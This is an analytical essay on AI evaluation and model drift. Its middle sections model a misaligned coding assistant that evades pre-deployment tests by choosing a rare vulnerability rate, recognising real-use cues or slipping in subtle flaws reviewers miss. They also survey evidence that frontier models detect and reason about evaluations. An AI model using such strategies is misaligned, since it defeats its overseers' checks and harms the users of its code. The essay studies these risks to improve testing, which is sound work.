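| Once a year | Imitates almost fully | 0 |

(Both rows assume an almost perfectly clear record, a belief of 0.5, and a gain of 1 from leaving a bad startup or a loss of 1 from leaving a good one. The investor has the same discount rate.)

The investor who can act more often does worse because its threat to leave gives a bad startup a reason to imitate a good one. The investor still learns something, but its belief never crosses the cutoff. For example, if its belief starts at 0.4, it quickly moves to either 0 or about 0.5. Withdrawing is at least as good as staying in both cases, so the record is worth nothing to the investor. A noisier record would be worth more, because bad startups would imitate good ones less. Ekmekci and colleagues show that when the investor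 can act often, its payoff is highest at some intermediate level of clarity.

### Results that look too good

Some agents can't raise their average result but can make it more variable. A weak fund manager, for instance, can take large risks and hope for a very good year. Espinosa and Ray study a principal who sees one result from such an agent in *Too Good To Be True?* (2022). Good agents have a higher average than bad ones, and each agent secretly chooses how noisy its result will be, above some minimum.

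Suppose bad agents score 50 on average and good ones 60, the smallest standard deviation an agent can choose is 5, and the principal starts out indifferent between keeping and replacing the agent. If every agent chose the minimum, the principal would keep those who score above 55, including 84 percent of the good agents and 16 percent of the bad ones. But a bad agent facing this rule would add as much noise as it could, raising its chance of passing to nearly half.

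In equilibrium, good agents choose the minimum standard deviation and bad agents choose one of about 11. The principal keeps only agents who score between 53.5 and 71.6, which includes 89 percent of the good agents and 35 percent of the bad ones. It replaces an agent who scores 75 because that score is about three times as likely to come from a bad agent as from a good one.

The upper limit disappears, leaving an ordinary cutoff, if the principal can see how much noise the agent chose, because bad agents then have to copy the good ones. It can also disappear if the principal already thinks well of the agent and even the least noisy results are fairly noisy. With a starting belief of 0.75 and a cutoff belief of 0.5, the smallest possible standard deviation must be at least about two thirds of the gap between the averages, or 6.7 points here.

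Espinosa and Ray report that the principal gains nothing from commitment in their model, unlike in Si and Zhou's. Their supplementary appendix lets agents also raise their average through effort, and bad agents still end up with lower averages and noisier results than good ones. A principal who benefits directly from that effort may even want to add noise, because if results revealed every agent's type perfectly, a bad agent would have no chance of being kept and so no reason to make the effort.

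The evidence from investment management is mixed. The head of Skandia Fund Management told the economist Hvide that it gradually dropped managers whose returns were too far above or below an index, an account that Espinosa and Ray repeat. But across mutual funds, investors put more money into funds that have done better, which looks more like an ordinary cutoff. Espinosa and Ray note that luck is large relative to skill in that industry, so their model allows for this pattern.

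### Why this is consistent with Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem compares two evaluations of an agent who behaves the same way under both. In Si and Zhou's model, too, a more precise test would always raise the principal's payoff if agents didn't change their effort. When they do, the scores carry different information. In the first example, a pass is about 19 times as likely from an agent of type 13 as from one of type 8 when the noise scale is 2. At a scale of 1, the type-8 agent prepares too, and the ratio falls to 1.05. An agent of type 6 still doesn't prepare, and the ratio between types 13 and 6 rises from 19 to over 400. So the more precise test is better at excluding very bad agents but worse at excluding moderately bad ones.

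The principal can't avoid this problem by ignoring some of the results afterwards, because the agents will already have prepared. It would have to convince them in advance that it will ignore those results, which again requires commitment.

Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, finds a similar difficulty when the principal sees the agent's work as well as its results. In Liu's model, an official chooses whether to attempt a reform and how hard to work on it. A principal who sees only the choice and its outcome can credibly keep officials who succeed and replace those who fail. If the principal also sees the work, a diligent official may convince it of their good intentions. It will then want to keep them even after a failure, so staying in office no longer depends on success. Seeing the work can still motivate officials in other ways, so Liu doesn't conclude that hiding it is always better.

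### What preparation could mean for an AI system

For an AI system, the most obvious counterpart of effort is the developer's work on a known benchmark. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the benchmark's, or release whichever version scores best on it. If training rewards behaviour that scores well on tests, the model will be prepared for the evaluation even if it doesn't want anything.

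Suppose an operator buys any model that gets at least 80 percent of a benchmark's questions right. A strong model gets each question right with probability 0.85. A weak one does so with probability 0.75, but tuning would raise this to 0.85 without making the model more useful.

| Questions | Weak model passes untuned | Strong or tuned model passes | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
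| 100 | 15% | 93% | 78 points |
| 500 | under 1% | over 99% | about 99 points |

If tuning costs 60 percent of the contract's value, the developer of the weak model won't tune for a 20-question benchmark but will for a 100-question one. A pass on the 20-question benchmark doubles the odds that the model is strong. A pass on the 100-question benchmark is no evidence of strength, because the strong model and the tuned weak model both pass 93 percent of the time. The longer benchmark is better only if the developer can't tune for it, in which case a pass multiplies the odds by about six. An operator should therefore make sure the developer hasn't seen the questions before paying for more of them.

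Comparing two models directly removes the fixed pass mark, but it helps only if the better model is also cheaper to tune. Si and Zhou's results depend on this assumption, which may fail for AI systems because a large developer with a mediocre model can afford more tuning than a small developer with a good one.

Hidden noise should be less of a problem with AI systems than with fund managers. An operator can run the same model many times and measure how much its results vary, so a developer gains little from making them erratic. The operator loses this protection if it relies on a single result that the developer has chosen to report.

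## An AI coding assistant facing 1,000 tests: what repeated passes prove

An AI system that could recognise tests might pass them without its developer tuning it for the benchmark, because it could behave well during the evaluation and differently afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a clean record proves about such a system, using the example of a coding assistant whose developer worries that it will write code with security vulnerabilities.

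The company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests before deciding whether to deploy it for 10,000 uses. In each test or use, the assistant either writes secure code or introduces a vulnerability. An aligned assistant shares the company's aims and always writes secure code. A misaligned one prefers to introduce vulnerabilities in real use, perhaps because its training went wrong or somebody sabotaged it. The company initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, and deploys it only if no test reveals a vulnerability.

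A misaligned system can defeat a test without having desires or understanding. Kovařík and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. In another of their examples, researchers wanted to avoid fast-replicating digital organisms but checked the replication rate only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others.

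### A fixed rate of bad behaviour

Suppose a misaligned assistant introduces a vulnerability into 1 percent of its outputs at random, both in tests and in use. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. An aligned assistant always passes, so if the odds of misalignment were even before testing, 1,000 passes lower them to less than 1 to 20,000.

This looks conclusive, but it depends on the assumed rate of 1 percent. The table adds two lower rates.

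| Rate of vulnerabilities | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Belief in misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if deployed | Chance of passing × vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 48% | 1 | 0.9 |

A clean record is strong evidence against frequent misbehaviour but weak evidence against rare misbehaviour. The last column shows the average harm a misaligned assistant does, counting the harm as zero if it fails a test. The assistant does the most harm on average when it misbehaves at a rate of 0.1 percent, so it would prefer that rate if it could choose among the three.

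### A strategic assistant that cannot tell tests from use

Let the misaligned assistant choose the probability p of introducing a vulnerability. It can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks, so p is the same every time. It gets a payoff of 1 for each vulnerability in real use and 0 for each secure output, and also 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. Its expected payoff is

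(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p,

the chance of passing multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities afterwards. A small increase in p, call it x, raises the number of vulnerabilities by a proportion x/p and lowers the chance of passing by a proportion 1,000x/(1 − p). At the best rate the two are equal, so 1 − p = 1,000p and p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1000, or about 37 percent, and introduces about 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses.

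Bayes' rule shows how likely the assistant is to be misaligned after a pass, though Kovařík and colleagues don't do this calculation. Out of 100 assistants, all 50 aligned ones and about 18 of the 50 misaligned ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 percent to about 27 percent.

With N tests, the best rate is 1/(N + 1). The same arithmetic shows what more tests would do:

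| Tests | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes | Belief in misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6% | 27.8% | 909 |
| 100 | 37.0% | 27.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 26.9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 26.9% | 1 |

After the first few tests, the company learns almost nothing from further passes about whether the assistant is misaligned, because a misaligned assistant responds to more tests by misbehaving less often. That response is still valuable, since each tenfold increase in testing cuts the harm about tenfold. Repeated tests can therefore both keep misaligned systems out of use and make those that get through behave better. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), whose model in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* underlies part of this analysis, call these effects "screening" and "disciplining".

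### Whether tests detect or deter

The belief stays near 27 percent only if a misaligned assistant is exactly indifferent between writing secure code in real use and staying out of use. Let u be its payoff from a secure output in real use. Its best rate is then

p = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)],

or zero if that is negative. For 1,000 tests, this gives:

| Payoff from a secure output (u) | Rate of vulnerabilities | Chance of passing | Belief in misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
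|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 12% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

If the assistant dislikes writing secure code even slightly, it takes more risks and the tests catch it more often. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this case, more tests always improve detection and eventually make it almost certain. In the second row, 10,000 tests would reduce the chance of passing from 14 percent to 0.002 percent. If the assistant instead gets a small benefit from being in use, as in the last row, it never risks a vulnerability, so the tests prevent all the harm but reveal nothing about its type.

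The company can't observe u, and the clean record is the same in every row, so the company can't get a precise belief from the number of passes, even if it is sure that the assistant can't recognise tests. The model also assumes that a misaligned assistant knows roughly how many tests there are and what happens if it fails one. An assistant that knew less might choose a rate that served its purposes less well, which would usually make it easier to catch or less harmful.

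### Commitment and memory

Deterrence also requires a credible threat to withhold the assistant. Suppose u is zero and a vulnerability costs 500 times what a secure output is worth. After a failed test, the company knows that the assistant is misaligned, but also that it writes secure code 1,000 times out of 1,001, so deploying it would still seem profitable. An assistant that foresaw this would have no reason to hold back and would introduce vulnerabilities all the time. If a vulnerability costs 2,000 times what a secure output is worth, the company would lose by deploying an assistant that had failed, so the threat is credible even if the company hasn't committed to it in advance.

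Chen and colleagues show that a company can sometimes do better by deploying both aligned and misaligned systems than by detecting every misaligned one and deploying only the aligned ones, but only if it can commit to a deployment rule in advance. Suppose a good output gains the company 1 and a bad one loses it 1, while a misaligned system gains 9 from a bad output and loses 1 from a good one. Such a system will accept being deployed as long as it can misbehave at least a tenth of the time. If the company runs many tests and promises to deploy any system that meets a standard slightly below 90 percent good outputs, a misaligned system will aim just above that standard. With equal numbers of aligned and misaligned systems, the company earns nearly 0.9 per use on average, compared with 0.5 from perfect detection. This would be a poor policy for a coding assistant with access to confidential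 systems, where one bad output in ten could be disastrous.

An assistant that remembered its earlier tasks could count them and work out when the tests were over. This is easier to prevent with software than with an employee, because the company can start every task with a fresh copy that has the same memory. The company could instead randomize the number of tests, but Chen and colleagues find that this works only if the company can commit to its plan. If there is a maximum number of tests, a misaligned assistant that remembers passing them all knows that the next task is real and misbehaves. A company that isn't already confident in the assistant would therefore refuse to deploy it after that many tests. The task before then becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning applies to it. The company ends up making the same decision it would have made from its starting belief, without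 any tests.

### When the assistant sometimes knows

A more realistic assistant might recognise some tests and some real uses, and be unsure about the rest. A misaligned one behaves well whenever it is sure it is being tested and badly whenever it is sure it is in real use. When it is unsure, its behaviour depends on whether tests or real uses are more often recognisable. The table applies Chen and colleagues' equations with u set to zero, and extends them to a cue that is merely more common in use than in tests.

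| What the assistant recognises | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Belief in misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, after 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 27% | 10 | 1 |
| Half of the tests | 37% | 27% | 20 | 2 |
| 99% of the tests | 37% | 27% | 999 | 100 |
| A cue present in 10% of uses and 1% of tests | 37% | 27% | 100 | 10 |
| 1% of real uses, with certainty | 100% | 50% | 100 | 100 |

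Tests that the assistant recognises as tests are mostly wasted. If it recognises half of them, 1,000 tests deter it about as well as 500 convincing ones would, and the company can compensate by running more.

A worse problem arises if the assistant can recognise some real uses. If it can identify even 1 real use in 100 with certainty, it can behave perfectly whenever it is in doubt and misbehave only when it is certain. It then passes every test, so the results provide no evidence, and more tests would neither detect nor deter it. With 1,000 tests, this happens once the assistant recognises more than about 1 real use in 1,000. The date can be enough of a cue. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges until several months after an update was installed, when software in the update began to reject them.

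Tests are more useful if the assistant dislikes behaving well. With u at −0.01, Chen and colleagues' condition implies that enough tests will almost certainly catch the assistant as long as it recognises less than about 1 percent of its real uses. They also prove that enough tests will catch any assistant with a negative u if every cue that appears in use also appears regularly in tests, however informative the cues are on average. A company should therefore look for features of real use that are missing from its tests, and add them, before paying for more tests of the same kind.

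### Harm that the evaluator cannot recognise

So far, the company has noticed every vulnerability in a test. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which is the most harmful thing the assistant can do without any risk of detection, such as writing code with a weakness too subtle for the reviewers to find. In this model, a misaligned assistant never writes truly secure code, because pretending is just as safe for it and has a higher payoff.

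The earlier formula still applies if u is the payoff from pretending. If a subtle weakness is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as an obvious one, it will pretend every time and pass all 1,000 tests. The company would see no vulnerabilities in testing and get 10,000 slightly flawed outputs in use. Better reviewers would help here, but more tests would not. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer can, without tests, limit the damage from a misaligned AI by choosing what information and discretion to give it.

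Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose an aligned assistant accidentally introduces a vulnerability into 1 in 1,000 outputs. It would pass all 1,000 tests only 37 percent of the time, the same rate as the strategic assistant when u is zero. The company would reject most aligned assistants, and a pass would leave its belief that the assistant is aligned at 50 percent.

### Evidence on evaluation awareness

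Whether these models describe real systems depends partly on evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a record came from a test, and the record's score was the share of answers that said it did. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025), using 1,000 records, had found a best score of 0.83 overall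 and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts on its own.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without a prompt, assuming the models answer honestly. The scores also partly reflect writing style. Differences between the models that wrote the real sessions explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like those sessions looked. An average is also not quite the right measure for the coding assistant, because a system with a score of 0.76 that is certain about a few real uses could be harder to test than one with a score of 0.89 that is never certain.

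Researchers also look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues report from earlier work that Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Anthropic says in the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5 that such remarks were significantly more frequent than in earlier models. Rates were lower in a safety benchmark for models that control robots. *SayDo* (2026) found signs of suspicion in 19 percent of hazardous tasks with a single exchange, and in 6 percent of those where the model went on to control the robot step by step. Most of these signs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

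A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are lower limits. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. Researchers look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for all six, test prompts were separated from real ones with a score above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports an estimate that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29 percent of records from its main behavioural tests.

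The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is more mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about testing. The model then sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar result for covert actions. These experiments are more informative than correlations because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, although they may have changed other things in the model too.

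In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which compliance differed by more than 1 percentage point in only five. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" but considers the trend worth watching.

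So we can no longer safely assume that the newest systems never recognise tests. The model's assumption that systems act strategically has much less support, because none of these studies shows a system choosing how often to misbehave in order to get past a known number of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

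### Whether realistic tests are enough

Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, so that evaluation awareness won't matter, and there is some evidence for this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues the beginnings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. Models suspect a test about as often in these as in ordinary use. The Beam model's developer ran a related check and found that the model mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The exception was a test of attempts to talk it out of its safeguards, where it sometimes pointed out the attempt.

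Replayed conversations give tests the cues of ordinary use, but they can't easily cover situations that haven't happened yet. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself, and says the second kind may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the details are. Replays may also keep traces of the model that produced them. When Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real sessions and had another model rewrite them, the original model's style still affected how test-like the sessions looked.

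Kovařík and colleagues regard the optimistic view as speculation about future methods and systems, and think researchers should settle the question by developing the methods and trying them. More capable AI will help developers build realistic tests, but it will also be better at telling them from reality, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster. They give a similar reply to people who expect interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to expose a scheming system. An advanced system might learn to make that evidence less informative too, though this may be harder than passing a standard benchmark. They also consider the opposite objection, that testing is bound to fail for far more capable systems and so creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík has some sympathy with this objection, but he and his colleagues consider the evidence for it far from conclusive.

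Kovařík and colleagues use deliberately simple games, which leave out the cost of testing and the effect of the assistant's actions on the company's payoff, and they warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. Even a very large test set can't make the harm as small as we like if the assistant can cause harm that reviewers don't notice, or if it is sometimes certain that a task is real, so the example of the assistant that can't recognise tests doesn't generalise to these cases.

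## An interviewing agent scored every two weeks: how long an evaluation stays valid

The coding assistant underwent all its tests before deployment and stayed the same afterwards. An AI agent in daily use can change from one week to the next, and so can the people who score it. Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video, is a well-documented example. micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work, uses it to interview candidates, and in 2026 Zara held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Zhang and Esposito analysed five months of its evaluations. Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, so the study isn't independent of the firm.

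From late March to late August, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Their checklist covered nine areas, including audio quality, conversation structure and latency (how long the agent takes to reply). Zhang and Esposito average the nine scores into a reliability index, measured in standard deviations across recordings. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data or audio badly out of sync with the video. A log of code changes shows three production releases that affected Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

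### Hidden reliability and severe reviewers

In the model, the agent's true reliability changes every week:

new reliability = old reliability + effect of repairs + drift

Drift averages zero and has a variance of q per week, much like the drifting ability of Holmström's managers. The firm can't observe reliability directly. It sees only

score = reliability + reviewer effect + noise,

where a strict reviewer has a negative effect. If the variance of the firm's uncertainty is P just after a batch, it grows to P + qs after s weeks. A new batch of n recordings, each with noise variance σ², adds n/σ² to the precision of the firm's belief. It can't remove the reviewer effect, however large n is.

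### How a strict reviewer hid an improvement

Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch. Because A and B scored recordings from the same dates, Zhang and Esposito could compare the two reviewers' scores for the same agent. On average, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

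Adjusted for how strictly each reviewer scored, Zara's estimated reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between the first batch and the last complete batch, on 10 August. The unadjusted average barely changed because the stricter reviewer started while the agent was improving.

| Change from 9 May to 10 August | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Agent's reliability, adjusted | +0.48 |
| Effect of the change in reviewers | −0.34 |
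| Unadjusted average | +0.13 |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Suppose micro1 had been considering a rival agent that reviewer A rated 0.30 above Zara in early May. By August, Zara's unadjusted average would still be 0.17 below the rival's score, so the firm would replace Zara. But on reviewer A's scale, Zara would be 0.18 above the rival, so the firm should keep it. Scoring more recordings would only have made the firm more confident in the wrong decision. Even if Zara hadn't changed, the new reviewers would have lowered its average by about 0.36 in the batch of 21 May.

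Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer who scores in every batch. They apply the same rule to AI models that act as judges, since a new version of the judge is in effect a new reviewer.

Subtracting a single number for each reviewer isn't enough, because the gap between reviewers differs by criterion. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations below A's on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and B flagged critical failures less often than A did. A firm that relied on B's unadjusted scores might have spent its repair budget on latency when another area was worse.

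The adjustment also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, but the gap between A and B varied more than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90 across nine batches. Reviewer A's scores alone still show a similar improvement, of 0.12 standard deviations a month compared with 0.10 after the adjustment. Neither estimate would show whether both reviewers had gradually become more lenient.

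The candidates changed too. Software roles rose from 17 percent of interviews in March to 27 percent in May, and referrals fell from 79 percent of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44 percent for those posted in August. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from interviews that were easier to conduct. Zhang and Esposito think this probably doesn't explain all of it, because the areas that improved match the ones engineers had worked on. For example, the share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63 to 23 percent.

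The index also did not reflect a temporary rise in critical failures. Around the April release, the index rose by 0.20 while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The smoothed rate went from 2.8 percent in March to 6.3 percent in early May, then fell to 2.5 percent by August. In May, a firm that looked only at the index would have kept the agent, while one that gave critical failures a lot of weight might have paused it. Zara may not have caused some of these failures, because a defect in the recording system could overwrite the first part of an interview when a candidate reconnected.

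### How quickly the evidence ages

Zhang and Esposito estimate that reliability drifts by 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, excluding changes around production releases. The table shows what this means for a firm that stops evaluating after the last batch and releases nothing new.

| Weeks since the last batch | Standard deviation of the firm's uncertainty | Fresh recordings that would be as informative as an old batch of 200 |
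|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 9 |

(The last column follows from the estimated drift and the variation between interviews.)

After about five weeks, the uncertainty is as large as the index's biggest change around a release. The firm could then no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened since its last evaluation. But 14 batches are too few to estimate the drift rate precisely, and the 95 percent interval for the five-week figure runs from 1 to 21 weeks.

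The five-week figure also depends heavily on a jump of about 0.34 in the index between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last production release. Excluding this jump as well as the releases lowers Zhang and Esposito's estimate of weekly drift to zero, although a rate as high as 0.151 is still consistent with the data. Part of the jump may come from the reviewer adjustment. On 1 June, reviewer B scored only 0.53 below reviewer A, so adding back 0.79 puts that batch about 0.13 higher than A's scores alone would.

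Reliability therefore seems to have changed in a few steps rather than gradually, so an old result may stay accurate for months and then suddenly become wrong. The five weeks make more sense as a warning about relying on release records than as an expiry date for each evaluation.

### How often to evaluate

For steady drift, the model gives the best interval between batches. Let c be the cost of a batch and h the number of weeks between batches. Suppose an error in the firm's estimate of reliability costs κ times the square of that error per week. The average cost per week is then

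c/h + κqh/2,

plus a part that hardly depends on h if each batch is large. The first term is the cost of evaluating, and the second is the loss from drift since the last batch. A longer interval lowers the first and raises the second. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

h* = √(2c/(κq)).

The best interval therefore halves if either the drift q or the loss weight quadruples, and doubles if a batch costs four times as much. Since q is a variance, it quadruples when the typical weekly movement doubles.

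Zhang and Esposito don't calculate h* for micro1 because they don't know the cost of a batch or the loss weight. They report that reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. If a batch costs $3,600, the two-week schedule would be right with a κ of about $240,000, meaning that misjudging reliability by 0.2 standard deviations costs about $9,600 a week. The table keeps these values and varies only the drift, from one end of its 95 percent interval to the other.

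| Typical weekly drift | Best interval |
|---|---|
| 0.041 (lower limit) | about 4 weeks |
| 0.086 (estimate) | 2 weeks |
| 0.180 (upper limit) | about 1 week |

The interval is less sensitive than the five-week horizon to errors in the drift estimate, because it depends on the square root of q.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluation must be continuous. In Zhang and Esposito's model, it would have to be literally continuous only if drift were infinitely fast or evaluation were free. The formula also assumes that the firm can repair the agent whenever a batch shows a problem, which was probably not the case at micro1.

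### Repair capacity

Evaluation is worth nothing to a firm that can't repair its agent and has no other decision to make. Zhang and Esposito show that its value doesn't necessarily rise steadily as the firm's capacity for repairs grows. In their example, exactly one of an agent's two suspect components is faulty, and each is equally likely to be. Repairing the faulty one prevents a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. A perfect evaluation reveals which component is faulty.

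| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Expected gain with evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

When the firm can make only one repair, the evaluation saves it from guessing which component to fix. If it can make two, it can repair both components, and the evaluation saves only the cost of the needless repair, which would be nothing if repairs were free.

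Zhang and Esposito's model doesn't include replacing the agent. A firm with no engineers but a good alternative supplier can act on a bad result, so evaluation can still be valuable to it. The zero in the first row therefore applies only to firms that can neither repair nor replace the agent.

At micro1, Zara received new scores about every two weeks, but only three releases changed its behaviour in five months. This suggests that results arrived faster than micro1 could act on them, although the pattern would be the same if it chose to bundle many changes into each release. If a firm can release only every two months, evaluating more often may add little, and a batch of evaluations just before each release decision may be worth more than one just after it.

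An evaluation before release can also stop a bad change from reaching users. Between mid-May and the end of June, reviewers' overall ratings of a test version of Zara fell from 8.5 out of 10 to below 3. In June, engineers changed how it reconnects after a dropped call, but the ratings had started falling about three weeks before the first change. The regression never reached production. The records don't show whether the ratings or the engineers' own tests prompted them to undo one of the changes. The nine checklist scores barely moved, so a firm that had dropped the overall rating as too subjective would have missed the problem.

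### Support tickets and the cost of the programme

If the scores measure something that matters to candidates, complaints should fall as reliability rises. Between May and September, interview-related support tickets fell by about 10 percent a month relative to technical-issue tickets. The number of interview-related tickets didn't fall, but technical-issue tickets grew faster. The number of interviews also roughly doubled, and tickets per interview fell by about 7 percent a month. This supports the adjusted scores' finding that reliability improved, but not their estimate of how much, because only some candidates who experience a failure complain, and some may complain more readily than others.

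In September, micro1 received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical-issue tickets had stayed at its May level. If handling a ticket costs $100, the savings cover the reviewers' pay as long as the evaluation programme caused at least 18 percent of that reduction. At $25 per ticket, the programme must have caused at least 73 percent. Zhang and Esposito note that September is a favourable month and that the average reduction from June to September was much smaller. Their costs also leave out the engineers' time.

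Nobody knows what share of the reduction the programme caused. Micro1 evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no unevaluated agent to compare it with. Code changes didn't cluster in the week after reviewers finished a batch, but the test would have missed a real link more than half the time. Zhang and Esposito suggest that firms measure the effect by recording which finding led to each repair and deliberately varying how much they evaluate over time.

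### Models that change under a fixed name

Zara's log doesn't show what caused the jump in late May. Somebody at micro1 may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the candidates may have been different, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. There is good evidence from other systems that the last explanation is realistic.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some Claude models give worse answers for weeks. On 5 August, one bug began sending 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

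The early stage would have been hard to catch. Suppose a model normally passes 80 percent of tests, and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the pass rate falls only to 79.4 percent, and an evaluator would need about 24,000 tests for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. At 16 percent, about 70 tests would be enough, if they ran on the production system during the bad period. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

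In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software calls a hosted model, from outside for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The suppliers they contacted didn't reply or declined to give details, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed.

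Only some suppliers reveal token probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change in the model will make it favour one of them. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

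If changes arrive at random at a rate of 0.86 a year, an endpoint has a 27 percent chance of at least one change during the 19 weeks between Zara's first batch and its last complete one. So a supplier's update is a plausible explanation for the late-May jump, but not an especially likely one.

These checks are far cheaper than human reviewers. Hourly monitoring with the first method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With the second, it costs about $0.52 on the cheaper endpoints in that study. A firm could run one of these checks all the time and order a new batch of scored recordings whenever the check detects a change, as well as after each of the firm's own releases. It would need a strict threshold, because hourly checks give many chances for a false alarm. The checks also don't show whether a change made the model better or worse.

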